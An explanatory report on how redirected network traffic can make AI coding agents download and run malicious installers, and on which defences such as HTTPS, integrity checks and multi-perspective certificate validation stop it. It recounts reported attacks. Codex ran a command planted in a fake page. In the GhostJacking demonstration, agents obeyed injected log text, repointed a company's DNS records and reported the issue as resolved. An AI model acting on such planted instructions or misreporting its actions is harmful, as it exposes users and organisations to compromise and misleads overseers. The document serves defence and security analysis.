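# How redirected network traffic can make an AI agent run malicious scripts, and which defences stop it

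## What does an AI agent trust when it downloads something and runs it?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as shell commands, and ordinary software carries them out. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) lists an agent's parts as a language model, a system prompt that sets the agent's role, a set of tools, and the code that passes arguments to those tools and returns their results. To run a command, the model produces a structured message called a tool call. The software runs the command on the host, which can be a machine, virtual machine or container, and returns the output to the model, which chooses the next step.

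The host is often a developer's own laptop. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs either there or in containers that OpenAI manages, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. On a laptop, Codex by default has no network access and asks before running a command that needs it. A single flag turns off both the confinement and the approval requests. A setting that lets an agent run commands without a person confirming each one is generally called auto-approval.

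Much of an agent's work is downloading and running other people's code. In traffic redirection, an attacker diverts requests meant for one server to another that the attacker controls. If this works, the agent receives the attacker's file under the name it asked for. Whether that file runs depends on a few checks, most of them done by the download tools rather than the model.

### Why agents download so much

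Other people's code often fails to run on the first try. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) cites a study of Harvard's public research archive in which only 25% of files in the statistics language R ran at the first attempt, and another in which over 90% of published Jupyter notebooks did not list the outside software they needed. Fixing this by hand is slow, but an agent can install something, read the error message, and install something else until the project works.

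Installing one package tends to install others. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) cites a finding that installing the average package from npm, the main JavaScript registry, means implicitly trusting 79 third-party packages and 39 maintainers. Python's standard install command can also run code from a package during installation. Agents also fetch standalone installers, whole git repositories, and two newer kinds of download that exist only because of agents.

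Skills and tool servers both extend what an agent can do. Anthropic created the skill format and later published it as an open standard. The Agent Skills site describes a skill as a folder with a file of instructions and, optionally, scripts. An agent reads only each skill's name and description at startup, loads the full instructions when a task matches, and may then run the bundled code. A tool server is a program that offers an agent extra tools, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes as the de facto standard for this purpose. Some tool servers are remote services. Others, as Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains, are programs that users download and run on their own machines.

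*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 agent setups in public GitHub repositories and found that 9.8% declared an MCP package without pinning it to an exact version. The study counted declarations and did not measure what happened when anyone ran the packages.

*AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes other researchers' experiment on files that companies publish for AI systems to read. The researchers collected 8,265 such files and found 120 that pointed to packages or domain names nobody had registered. They registered a handful of these names and put up packages that contacted their server when run. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company had contacted the server, and a few dozen more followed. Records of which process had started each installation pointed to coding agents,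 including Codex and Claude. The experiment involved no network tampering, but it shows that agents inside large firms install packages named in documentation.

### One download, step by step

Suppose a developer asks an agent to set up a project whose README says to download `install.sh` from `https://example.org` and run it. The agent runs a command that downloads the file and passes it to bash, which executes shell scripts. The README contains no malicious instructions, the address is correct, and the owner of example.org means no harm.

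The host first needs a network address for example.org. It asks a resolver, a server that finds the address for a name through the Domain Name System (DNS), and uses whatever answer comes back. The blogger dstreefkerk (2026), in *The curl*, a post about install commands of this kind, points out that nothing authenticates the answer unless the domain uses DNSSEC, an extension that signs DNS records. At this step the host therefore relies on the resolver and on nobody else being able to answer in its place. A forged answer can send the download tool to an attacker's machine before any encryption begins, which is harmless if a later step catches it. Software that filters traffic by name has the same weakness. Codex can restrict commands to a list of approved domains, but OpenAI still advises adding controls at a lower layer "if hostile DNS is in scope".

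Once the host has an address, it sends out packets, which routers belonging to different operators forward. Each router uses its own table of which neighbour is closer to the destination, and the host cannot check the path. A router with a false table can send the packets to the wrong place even if the DNS answer was right. An on-path attacker (or man in the middle), who sits between the two machines, can read or change the packets that pass. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) advises designers of internet protocols to assume an attacker who can read any packet, and remove, change or forge packets without detection. That assumption is reasonable for an agent's downloads too, because neither the DNS lookup nor the route has given the host any evidence of who is at the other end.

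TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS, provides the first such evidence. The server presents a certificate, a signed statement by a certificate authority that a given public key belongs to example.org, and proves that it holds the matching private key. The download tool checks that the certificate names the right site and that its signature leads back to an authority on the host's list of trusted authorities. The two sides then encrypt what they send and can detect any alteration. In a University of Minnesota lab exercise, students download Wikipedia's front page through an intercepting program whose certificate authority the host does not recognise. The download tool reports that it cannot verify the certificate and stops.

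So a redirection that gets past both DNS and routing should still end in an error message, provided that the certificate authorities are careful about whom they certify and the tool actually checks the certificate. A mistake here does far more harm than a false DNS answer, because the host now has a private, tamper-proof connection to the attacker. Rescorla and Korver give the example of a message from Alice, where knowing that nobody altered it is of little use unless Alice, and not the attacker, sent it. If the README had given an `http://` address, there would be no certificate to check, and a forged lookup or a diverted route would be enough for the attack to work.

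Next come the bytes of the file. TLS identifies the server that sent them, which leaves open whether they are the bytes the publisher intended. Many downloads come from mirrors, caches or hosting companies that the publisher does not run, and SLSA's *Supply chain threats* lists a case in which a researcher ran mirrors of several popular package registries and could have served malicious packages from them. (SLSA is a public framework for securing the way software gets built and distributed.)

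An integrity check tests the content of a file, using a hash or a signature. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the file. It changes if any byte of the file changes, so a hash obtained beforehand from a reliable place exposes a substitute. A signature is made with the publisher's private key, and anyone with the public key can use it to check who approved the file. The ordinary command for fetching `install.sh` checks neither. Monperrus (2026), in *Practical Agentic Software Supply Chain Security*, notes that publishers rarely provide hashes for such scripts, and that an attacker who also controls the place where the hash is kept can replace both the script and its hash. In practice, the host therefore accepts whatever file arrives over a connection it has accepted.

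Bash then executes the script's lines in order, with the agent's permissions and without checking where the script came from. On a laptop, those permissions are usually the developer's own, as Monperrus stresses, and they extend to the developer's files and credentials. In the popular one-line form, which sends the download tool's output straight into the shell, the script is never saved as a file that someone could inspect first. If an attacker has replaced the script, running it can compromise the whole host, or as much of it as the agent can reach.

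Isolation helps, but how much depends on what is in the container when a downloaded script runs. The cloud version of Codex has network access during a setup phase, when it installs dependencies, and by default works offline after that. The passwords and keys a user has configured are removed before the agent phase starts, which protects them from the agent's later actions, but they are present during setup, when third-party installers run.

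Bagmar and Saraf argue that developers have long caught some bad installs by glancing at a command before pressing Enter, and that agents remove this check. None of the four harnesses they tested (a harness is the agent software around the model) automatically checked package names, versions or sources. But a glance at the command never did much against redirection, because the command is exactly the one the publisher recommends, whether example.org or the attacker answers the request. An approval prompt that shows only the command therefore gives the developer no sign of the redirection.

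### What the attacker can and cannot do

A threat model lists the powers an attacker is assumed to have. For redirected downloads, the attacker controls where the agent's requests arrive, and can answer them directly or pass them on and alter the replies. The attacker does not control the host, the model or the publisher's signing keys. This is close to the usual threat model for the internet, which Rescorla and Korver describe as one where the attacker controls the channel between two machines but has not compromised either machine.

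The exclusions keep the problem from becoming trivial. An attacker who already runs code on the host doesn't need to redirect a download, and one who can alter the model can make it issue any command. An attacker with the publisher's signing keys could sign a malicious file that would pass any signature check the real file passes.

Attacks differ in whether the attacker can obtain a valid certificate for example.org, which depends on how certificate authorities issue them. Attacks also differ in whether the diverted traffic includes the agent's requests to its model provider, which cross the network too.

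Redirection is a small part of the range of software supply chain attacks. *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Ladisa, Ponta and colleagues, 2023) classifies 117 ways of getting malicious code into open-source software and its users' machines. It groups man-in-the-middle attacks, forged DNS entries and tampering with web addresses on the user's own machine under "mask legitimate package". In all of these, the attacker works on resources outside the legitimate project, so the project's code and its maintainers' accounts can be uncompromised.

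### Malicious publishers and hostile text

Redirection differs from a malicious release because the publisher's own file is still clean. If the owner of example.org ships a harmful `install.sh`, the lookup, route, certificate, hash and signature are all correct, so checking them won't help. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* treats the two cases separately for this reason. Consumers can counter tampering in the distribution channel, including in transit, by verifying what arrives. SLSA offers no technical control for a producer who means harm, and describes deciding whom to trust as "a judgement call with no straightforward answer".

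Several well-known attacks on coding agents rely on a malicious publisher, even where terms such as DNS suggest redirected traffic. In June 2026 Mozilla's 0DIN team showed that a clean-looking repository could lead Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through routine setup steps to a payload that gave the attacker a command line on the developer's machine. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* reports that the payload was stored in DNS. The attack did not depend on forging anyone's DNS lookup. The unregistered names in Schneier's account are similar, since whoever registers an abandoned domain is its real owner and can get a real certificate for it.

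Bagmar and Saraf use "redirect" to mean an edit to a README or requirements file that names an untrusted package server, so the agent's requests go to that server as written. Across nine combinations of harness and model, agents reliably caught obvious misspellings of package names, but almost all missed untrusted sources, even though the project's files often showed the source. A diverted network request gives the agent even less to notice, because the package name and the source are both correct.

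Prompt injection is hostile text that a model treats as instructions. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) calls it direct when the attacker talks to the model and indirect when the attacker manipulates outside content that the system later processes. *CommandSans* (2025) defines the indirect kind as maliciously modified tool responses. That definition covers a reply from the wrong server as well as a doctored web page. Redirection is a way to get content to the agent, whereas prompt injection concerns what the content does to the model, so the two can occur together or separately.

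If the agent downloads `install.sh` and pipes it into bash, the attacker only has to return a malicious script. The attacker doesn't need to deceive the model, because the agent's command runs whatever comes back. If the agent requests a documentation page or a weather forecast, the attacker can return instructions instead, but the attack succeeds only if the model follows them.

Nußer's *Man-in-the-middle attacks on AI agents in practice* demonstrated two attacks in March 2026 against Codex running with approvals off. Nußer let the agent's traffic to OpenAI through and diverted the rest. In the first test, Codex was asked about the weather, received a page of supposed network configuration steps, and ran the command it contained. In the second, a fake GitHub server returned the repositories Codex had requested with a backdoor added. Neither attack would have worked over HTTPS if Codex had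 not overridden certificate errors.

Some models fall for hostile text much more often than others. When Lupinacci and colleagues planted instructions in documents that an agent would retrieve, 15 of 18 models installed and ran malware. Those were models from July 2025, so the figure is a poor guide to current ones. Attacks through a downloaded script do not depend on the model falling for hostile text.

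Research on defending agents has mostly looked at hostile text and left out network attacks. Sequeira and Iqbal assume that all retrieved content reaches the agent without tampering, and name man-in-the-middle attacks and DNS spoofing as out of scope. *AgentSentry* (2026), an unrelated system with nearly the same name, excludes network compromise, and *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a study of tool servers, excludes transport compromise. These exclusions are legitimate, since a threat model is partly meant to rule things out. Such defences would also probably treat a redirected page full of instructions much like any other hostile page.

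Redirected traffic can defeat a defence that treats some sources as safe. Sequeira and Iqbal divide an agent's retrieval tools into trusted and untrusted, and assume that only the untrusted ones can return an attacker's text. If a trusted tool fetches its data over the network and an attacker answers in place of the real source, the label is wrong. Their system blocked 94.3% of otherwise successful injections in tests, but that figure does not cover this case. A redirected `install.sh` is even harder for this type of defence to stop, because the defence is designed to block actions that the user did not authorise, and the user did ask for the installer.

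## How can an attacker send the agent's requests to another server?

To replace `install.sh` in the example, an attacker must control something the request depends on, such as the Wi-Fi, a router, the domain's DNS records or the server itself. An attacker close to the agent's host can give false DNS answers to a few machines while the domain's records stay correct. An attacker closer to the publisher can change the records, the route or the server for everyone.

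This difference largely determines whether the attacker can get a valid certificate for example.org. Before issuing one, a certificate authority normally checks that the applicant controls the domain, by looking up a DNS record or fetching a file from the site. The authority makes this check from its own network, so an attacker on a café's Wi-Fi can't influence it, but one who has changed the domain's records can pass it.

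### The local network

When a laptop joins a network, it normally uses the DNS resolver and router that the network assigns, without verifying either. Someone who sets up a Wi-Fi access point with a familiar name can therefore choose both, and can read or change anything the laptop sends unencrypted. On an existing network, an attacker may be able to do the same by impersonating the router, because the protocol that machines use to find each other locally has no authentication either. Well-run office networks filter out these forged messages, but many home and café networks don't.

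The attacker has to be within radio range or already control a machine on the network. They can redirect traffic only from devices on that network, and the redirection ends when the attacker or the laptop leaves. Running the agent in a container on the laptop doesn't help, since the container uses the laptop's connection. An agent that runs in its vendor's cloud is out of reach because its downloads don't pass through the developer's Wi-Fi, office router or internet provider. Attackers in these nearby positions therefore mainly threaten agents that run on people's own machines.

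### A compromised router

An attacker who takes over the router itself doesn't need to be nearby and can continue the attack until someone cleans or replaces the device. In November 2025 the security company ESET described EdgeStepper, a program that a China-aligned espionage group called PlushDaemon installs on routers and similar equipment. ESET thinks the group gets in through flaws in the device's software or weak or default administrator passwords. This is partly guesswork, because ESET recovered EdgeStepper but none of the other tools it believes the group put on the devices.

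EdgeStepper changes the router's forwarding rules so that DNS queries go to EdgeStepper, which forwards them to a DNS server that the attackers run. That server checks whether the requested name is related to software updates and, if so, replies with the address of another machine, which ESET calls the hijacking node. Sometimes one machine is both the DNS server and the hijacking node. Other queries presumably get correct answers, since users would otherwise soon notice a problem.

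ESET traced the attack on Sogou Pinyin, a program for typing Chinese. Sogou's updater contacts its server over plain HTTP. The hijacking node replies with an instruction to download a file from `ime.sogou.com`, a genuine Sogou address. When the updater requests that file, the router's false DNS answer sends it back to the hijacking node, which supplies the attackers' program. That program fetches a second one, which installs the group's backdoor. A log of the domain names requested during the update would show only Sogou's. ESET says the group hijacks updates for many other popular Chinese programs in similar ways.

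ESET recorded victims of these malicious updates in the United States in 2019, Taiwan in 2021 and 2024, mainland China from 2021 to 2024, Hong Kong and New Zealand in 2023, and Cambodia in 2025. They include a university in Beijing, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, a Cambodian company in the car industry and a branch of a Japanese manufacturer. ESET does not say how long any single router stayed infected. When EdgeStepper shuts down, it deletes the forwarding rules it added, which leaves less for an investigator to find.

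The rules apply only to unencrypted DNS. This program would not have intercepted encrypted lookups, although whoever controls a router can also divert packets by their destination address. Any machine behind the router can be affected, including build servers and machines that run agents. A download tool started by an agent normally uses the same kind of lookup as Sogou's updater, so the attackers would only have to add a package registry to the names their DNS server looks for. However, most registries use HTTPS, and for those the false DNS answer should cause a certificate error.

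The security company Volexity found a program with a similar purpose, CATCHDNS, on an organisation's firewall. In that case, the attackers altered web pages to prompt users to update their browser, and the "update" came from the attackers' server. CATCHDNS also lets attackers restrict forged web responses to requests from one network address and stop after a set number of responses. A defender who repeats a suspicious download from another machine, or a day later, may therefore get the genuine file and conclude that nothing is wrong.

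### The internet provider's DNS

That August 2024 Volexity report mainly describes an attack further from the victim. In mid-2023, the company responded to several incidents in which a group it calls StormBamboo, also known as Evasive Panda, had infected Macs and Windows machines with malware. Volexity first suspected a victim's own firewall, then established that false DNS answers were coming from the victim's internet provider. When the provider examined its traffic-routing equipment, rebooting devices and taking some offline, the false answers stopped immediately. Nobody identified which device the attackers had been using.

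StormBamboo chose programs that fetched updates over HTTP and did not properly check the signatures on installers. One was the media player 5KPlayer, which downloads a small text file each time it starts to check for a new version of a component called YoutubeDL. The attackers returned their own version of this file, which announced an update, and the player downloaded and ran a package containing their code without the user clicking on anything. An agent that installs software with auto-approval on is vulnerable in much the same way.

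Switching to a different resolver would not have helped. TechSpot reports that the attackers could also change the answers sent to people who used public DNS services such as Google's or Cloudflare's. Volexity's chief executive, Steven Adair, said that "this was not the hack of the ISP's DNS servers" but of the equipment that carries internet traffic. An unencrypted query to Google's resolver also passes through that equipment.

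IMDA, Singapore's telecommunications regulator, recommended several defences in an advisory on the campaign. One is to send DNS queries from random port numbers, which makes it harder for a distant attacker to guess the details a forged reply needs. This would do little against StormBamboo, which could read the port number from the query. DNSSEC, which IMDA also recommends, suits this attack better because it lets a resolver detect a changed record. But it only works if the domain's owner has signed the records and the signatures are checked on the victim's side of the compromised equipment. If a public resolver checks them and sends back an unprotected answer, equipment in between can still alter that answer.

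An attacker in this position could in principle redirect any of the provider's customers, though Volexity saw this happen only to selected organisations and domains. It dates the incidents to mid-2023 and doesn't say how long the provider's equipment had been giving false answers before that. Such attacks are hard to recognise. In April 2023, ESET suggested interception as the most likely cause of an earlier infection by the same group, but had no direct evidence for it.

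### The registrar or DNS account

A registrar is the company through which someone registers a domain, and it records which name servers hold the domain's DNS entries. An attacker who can log in to the publisher's account at the registrar, or at the company that runs those name servers, can point the domain at another server. Resolvers worldwide then return the attacker's address, even though they are working correctly. DNSSEC does little to stop an attacker with the registrar account, who can usually replace or remove the domain's DNSSEC settings too.

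CircleID's *DNS Hijacking Campaign Targets 12 Cryptocurrency Sites as Registrar-Level Compromise Investigated* describes a wave of such attacks on 30 and 31 October 2026, when visitors to at least 12 cryptocurrency sites landed on pages that tried to get them to sign away the contents of their wallets. A security firm found the same theft toolkit on all the sites. Kintsu, one of the operators, said attackers had taken its domain at the registrar level. It had registered the domain through Vercel Domains, and it reported the problem to Vercel and the registrar, Name.com. Another operator, Flap, confirmed a DNS hijack and looked into whether its domain provider was involved.

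By 2 November Vercel had counted 10 affected domains connected to its hosting, according to Basis Desk's *Name.com Probes Domain Hijacks Targeting 10 DeFi Front Ends* (2026), an AI-written summary of Vercel's notice. Name.com had restored all of them and was investigating. Vercel did not name the domains, so they may not all be among the 12 in the CircleID report. Vercel described the cause as unclear, and no one had confirmed how the attackers got in or whether all the hijacks had the same cause. Some of the victims concluded that the hijacks happened at the registrar level, but Name.com had not yet published an explanation.

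Blockaid's *Frontend Hijacking and the Web2 Attack Surface Threatening Web3 Protocols* describes five hijacks of cryptocurrency sites between 16 and 23 February 2026. Blockaid says that in all five cases the attacker deceived registrars' support staff into giving access to the victims' accounts, although its own entry for one site, Smithii, says that the way in has not been publicly confirmed. For another site, Avantis, the attacker obtained billing details in a support call and used them three days later to take over the domain. In each case, new certificates for the domain appeared on the day of the attack, and visitors saw the right address and the usual padlock.

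Sometimes an attacker needs only an email address to take over a domain. Krebs on Security (2024) reports on a group of hijacks in July 2024 that followed the transfer of many domains to the registrar Squarespace. Researchers said that if a domain's administrator had never set up a Squarespace account, anyone who entered that person's email address could get full control of the domain. samczsun, tayvano and AndrewMohawk (2024), who helped the victims, found that the attackers also intercepted email and took over some companies' Google Workspace accounts. For a software publisher, this could be worse than the redirection, because someone who reads its email can often reset the passwords on its other accounts, possibly including those it uses to release packages.

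Owners tend to notice a registrar hijack quickly because it affects every visitor. On 10 November 2026 an attacker deceived the registrar Namecheap and took over the website of Across, a service for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains. Across noticed within 15 minutes and had the domain back by the next day, according to Basis Desk's *Across Protocol Recovers Domain After Phishing Hijack* (2026). As Kintsu warned its users, the effects can last a little longer because resolvers keep old answers for a while.

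A hijack lasting a few minutes can be enough to compromise an agent's machine. An agent typically runs an installer once, and a backdoor from a malicious installer stays on the machine after the registrar has corrected the records. If a company builds a container image during the hijack, the malicious file goes into the image and then to every machine that uses it.

### An agent that changes the records for the attacker

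In August 2026 the Israeli startup Tenet Security showed that an attacker may be able to get DNS records changed without access to any account. The demonstration, which Tenet calls GhostJacking, relies on an agent that already has permission to edit the victim's records.

The attacker sends the victim's website a request that its firewall is certain to block. The request's User-Agent header, which normally names the visitor's browser, instead contains text written to look like a security scanner's finding. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* explains that Cloudflare's firewall blocks the request and records it word for word. When an employee later asks an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent takes the text for an instruction and points the company's domain at the attacker's server. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’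 Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* notes that the agent then reports the issue as resolved.

Tenet says the attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code. The agent was using Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model, and Cloudflare's recommended configuration was in place, according to Le Fil IA's *La faille de sécurité d'un agent IA ayant détourné le DNS* (2026), a French summary of VentureBeat's reporting. If Tenet made exactly ten attempts, a true success rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100% would fit that result. Sonnet 4.6 is no longer one of Anthropic's strongest models, and newer ones may refuse more often.

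The live demonstration, on 9 August at the DEF CON security conference, used a different agent, Cursor. SC Media reports that Cursor had one connection for reading Cloudflare's data and another for changing settings. Cursor edited the domain's A record, which holds its numerical address, and added a CNAME record, which makes one name an alias for another. With these changes, the attacker could reroute the company's web traffic and email.

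PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* points out that all of this took place in controlled laboratory tests. Tenet says it has identified 48 organisations with this kind of exposure, including six confirmed members of the Fortune 500, but it counted risky setups, not attacks. Tenet also used a second AI agent to write the hostile text. Each refusal from the target showed what wording it would accept, and the attacking agent revised the text until it worked. A model that refuses the first few versions may therefore still follow a later one if the attacker can practise on a copy.

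GhostJacking begins with prompt injection and then redirects traffic. The redirection puts the company's visitors at risk, because their own agents may be downloading installers from the hijacked domain. Those agents' requests go to the attacker even though the agents never received any hostile text.

The attack depends on one agent being able to both read text from outsiders and edit DNS records. Le Fil IA quotes a proposal by Steve Wilson of the security company Exabeam for separating these abilities. The agent may propose a specific change, but a control outside the model decides whether to apply it. Changes that fixed rules define as safe go through automatically, and a named person has to approve anything ambiguous or far-reaching. Wilson stresses that safety rules written into the prompt are only suggestions to the model. A change to where a company's main domain points would surely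 count as far-reaching, and such changes are rare enough that having a person approve each one would take very little time.

### Internet routing

An attacker can also divert the packets without tampering with DNS. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which blocks of addresses they can reach. BGP itself does not verify these announcements. If a network announces a block that belongs to someone else, some neighbouring networks may accept the announcement and pass it on. Announcing a smaller part of that block is especially effective, because routers prefer the most specific match.

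A BGP hijack requires control of a network, or of a router inside one, whose neighbours don't filter its announcements properly. It may divert traffic from one region or from much of the internet. Hijacks tend to last minutes or hours, because other networks can see the announcements and many organisations monitor them. Address owners can sign a statement of which network may announce their addresses, and many large networks now reject announcements that contradict it. The statement doesn't cover the rest of the path, so an attacker can still claim to have a short route to the rightful network.

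An attacker can also use a BGP hijack to forge DNS answers. In April 2018, attackers announced addresses belonging to Amazon's DNS service for about two hours and gave forged answers to lookups for MyEtherWallet, a cryptocurrency site. They did not have a valid certificate, so browsers displayed a warning, but some visitors clicked past it and lost roughly $150,000 in cryptocurrency.

### The hosting provider

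The DNS answer, the route and the certificate can all be genuine if the attacker controls the machine that serves the file or the hosting company's systems around it. The attacker can replace the file for everyone or send only certain visitors elsewhere. In 2025, attackers spent months diverting updates for some users of the text editor Notepad++ in this second way. Selective redirection is more likely to last, because most people who check the site, including its owner, get the genuine file.

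The attacker needs access to the hosting company or to the publisher's account with it. This is close to compromising the publisher, except that if the publisher signs its releases on a separate machine, the attacker doesn't get the signing key and can't produce a valid signature for a replacement release.

### Abandoned names

The easiest way for an attacker to receive the agent's requests is to take over an address that its owner has given up. *Dangling DNS* (Bachu, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. A company runs a service on Microsoft's Azure cloud and creates a DNS record that makes `analytics.mycompany.com` an alias for the service's Azure address. Later it deletes the service but forgets to delete the record. Months afterwards an attacker, who needs only a cloud account, creates a new Azure service under the old name, and the company's DNS record then sends visitors to it.

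Bachu is mainly worried about agents that read such a page, obey instructions hidden in it and leak internal data. This attack takes eight steps in the example. If the forgotten name used to serve an installer and an old README still points to it, the attacker only has to put a malicious file at the same address.

Real attackers look for these names. Portal and Burton's *Cloudy with a Chance of Hijacking Forgotten DNS Records Enable Scam Actor* describes a group called Hazy Hawk that takes over the abandoned cloud resources of well-known organisations. ICANN (2023), which coordinates the domain name system, warned registrars about a related problem with web hosting. It urged them not to leave such records behind and to check more strictly that a customer owns a domain before hosting it.

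Sometimes scripts or documents point directly to a storage location that no longer exists, with no forgotten DNS record involved. WindowsMode's *AI-Powered Exploitation of Dangling DNS* reports that the security firm watchTowr found 150 abandoned cloud storage locations, which received 8 million requests in two months. Many programs evidently keep requesting files after the owner has stopped providing them. An article on longform.social reports that SentinelOne, another security firm, warned its clients of more than 1,250 risks of subdomain takeover in a year, and that a single customer of the security firm Silent Push found over 2,000 exploitable records. These figures come from companies with an interest in the problem, and they count openings, many of which attackers may never have used.

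An attacker who takes over an abandoned name can reach only the people and programs that still use it, and there may be very few of them. But the attack can last for years, because the owner has stopped paying attention to the name. An agent working through an old repository is likely to use such a name, since old instructions contain old links. The unregistered names in Schneier's account pose a similar problem.

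### The positions compared

In the real attacks described above, PlushDaemon and StormBamboo targeted automatic updaters, and the registrar hijackers wanted cryptocurrency. As far as the published accounts show, none of the attacks were aimed at AI agents. But the false DNS answers that redirected the updaters would also have worked on an agent that pipes an `http://` script into bash.

The certificate column below applies when the nearer positions are on the victim's side. If the compromised router or internet provider serves the publisher instead, the certificate authority's check may pass through it, and the attacker may be able to interfere with the check.

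| Position | Access the attacker needs | Whose requests it can redirect | Could the attacker get a valid certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local network | Radio range, or a machine on the network | Devices on that network | Normally no |
| Router or firewall | Control of the device, through a flaw or a weak password | Everything behind the device | Normally no |
| Internet provider | Control of the provider's traffic equipment | Potentially all its customers | Normally no |
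| Registrar or DNS account | The account, support staff who can be deceived, or an agent with permission to edit records | Everyone who uses the domain | Yes, as in February 2026 |
| Internet routing (BGP) | A network whose neighbours accept false announcements | One region or much of the internet | Sometimes, if the authority's check takes the diverted route |
| Hosting provider | The server, the hosting company's systems or the publisher's hosting account | Everyone who downloads from the server, or selected visitors | Yes, and the existing one may be enough |
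| Abandoned name | A cloud account or the price of a domain | Anyone who still uses the old name | Usually yes |

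## When does HTTPS stop a redirected download?

HTTPS stops most redirected downloads, because the attacker's server can't pass the checks that a download tool makes before requesting the file. It doesn't help if the address starts with `http://`, if the attacker controls the real server, if the tool skips the checks, or if a certificate authority has issued the attacker a certificate for `example.org`.

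### What the download tool checks

Suppose the agent fetches `install.sh` with curl, the usual tool for such commands. Curl has verified certificates by default since October 2002, according to *disabling cert checks* (2025), a blog post by its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, on daniel.haxx.se.

Anyone can make a certificate for example.org in a few seconds, but curl rejects it unless its signature leads back to an authority on the host's list of trusted authorities.

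The certificate must also contain the name in the web address. An attacker can easily get a genuine certificate for a domain they own, but it has the wrong name. A false DNS answer doesn't change this, because curl checks the certificate against the name in the command, not the IP address that DNS returned.

The current date must also fall within the certificate's validity period, which limits how long an attacker can use a stolen key. This check also causes errors when there is no attack, for example when a publisher forgets to renew a certificate or the host's clock is wrong.

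Finally, the server must prove that it holds the private key matching its certificate by signing data from the current connection. Certificates are public, so an attacker can present a copy of example.org's real one, with its trusted issuer, correct name and valid dates. But the attacker can't produce the signature without the private key.

If any of this fails, curl closes the connection before requesting `install.sh`, and bash has nothing to run. This normally stops an attacker on the café Wi-Fi, in the developer's router or at the internet provider, which is probably why PlushDaemon and StormBamboo picked updaters that used plain HTTP.

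### Plain HTTP and compromised servers

An `http://` address skips all these checks, and so does an address without a prefix, such as `curl example.org/install.sh` in a README, because curl assumes HTTP. Many sites redirect HTTP requests to HTTPS, but an on-path attacker can answer the first request instead. Unlike browsers, curl doesn't remember which sites require HTTPS by default. Adding `--proto '=https'` to the command makes curl refuse any other protocol, even if a server redirects it to an HTTP address.

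A compromised web server, hosting company or content delivery network passes every HTTPS check if it holds the site's private key. Only a check on the file itself can then detect a malicious replacement.

### How an attacker can get a real certificate

Feisty Duck's *ACME CAA extensions to become mandatory* points out that anyone can request a certificate for any domain name. The main obstacle to getting one is domain validation, in which the certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the domain. Typically, the authority gives the applicant a random value to put on the website or in a DNS record, and issues the certificate if it finds the value there.

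The authority can't rely on HTTPS for this check, since the site may not have a certificate yet. It uses ordinary DNS and HTTP instead, which an attacker can tamper with (Cimaszewski, Birge-Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Cryptographically-Secured Domain Validation*). An attacker who controls the domain's DNS records can publish the value, or point the name at their own server and put the file there. An attacker who controls the route can receive the authority's request and answer it. In both cases the authority follows its procedure correctly but issues the certificate to the attacker.

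A site owner's choice of certificate authority offers little protection by itself. *Do CAA, CT, and DANE Interlink in Certificate Deployments?* (2024) notes that any trusted authority can issue a certificate for any site. Cimaszewski and colleagues count roughly 60 commercial authorities, and an attacker can apply to whichever is easiest to fool.

### KLAYswap, February 2022

KLAYswap was a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange whose web pages loaded a script, `kakao.min.js`, from a server belonging to another company, Kakao. On 3 February 2022, attackers used a BGP hijack to divert traffic for that server. *Attackers exploit fundamental flaw in the web’s security to steal $2 million*, by Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues, describes the rest of the attack, based on a report by the security firm S2W.

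The attackers asked the certificate authority ZeroSSL for a certificate for `developers.kakao.com`. ZeroSSL's validation request followed the false route to the attackers, who gave the expected answer and received a valid certificate. The certificate let them serve KLAYswap's users a changed script over HTTPS. The script sent the users' cryptocurrency to the attackers, and users lost about $2 million.

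Internet Society's *KlaySwap* (2022) dates the first false route to 1:04 UTC and the last to about 4:00, with interruptions. KLAYswap said the attack lasted two hours. Kakao and KLAYswap had both set up TLS correctly. Unlike in the MyEtherWallet hijack, users' browsers had no reason to show a warning.

The victims' browsers fetched a script from the correct address and ran it, much as an agent does when it pipes an installer into bash. An agent that downloaded a script from that Kakao server during the hijack could have received a malicious file without a certificate error.

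Phill Hallam-Baker, who helped create the certificate system at VeriSign, defended it in a comment on the Princeton post. He argued that its goal was only to make online shopping as safe as shopping in person. On this view, KLAYswap was at fault for relying on a script in the browser to move large sums. Birge-Lee agreed that KLAYswap could have avoided this attack by not loading outside scripts, but replied that the attackers could then have hijacked KLAYswap's own domain. Likewise, a software publisher can host its installer on its own server and still have its traffic hijacked.

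### Checking from several places

A BGP hijack often affects only part of the internet. If two networks announce the same block of addresses, other networks tend to choose whichever seems closer. A certificate authority that checks from one location may be in the affected part. If it also checks from other continents, some of its requests will probably reach the real server. That server doesn't have the random value, so the authority can refuse the certificate.

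Let's Encrypt, the largest authority, has done this since February 2020. It was still the only one when attackers hijacked Kakao's addresses, according to Birge-Lee and colleagues, so an attacker could get a certificate from another authority. The CA/Browser Forum, where authorities and browser makers agree on the rules for certificates, closed this gap with *Ballot SC067v3* (2024), which 22 authorities supported and none opposed.

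*Multi-Perspective Issuance Corroboration* requires a certificate authority to run its check from its main location and from several remote ones, each at least 500 km from the others. The required number of remote locations increases over time. With two to five of them, one may get a different result from the main location, and the last column is based on that allowance.

| In force from | Remote locations required | How many must agree with the main one |
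|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2025 | 2 | None, since the authority could issue anyway |
| 15 September 2025 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 March 2026 | 3 | 2 |
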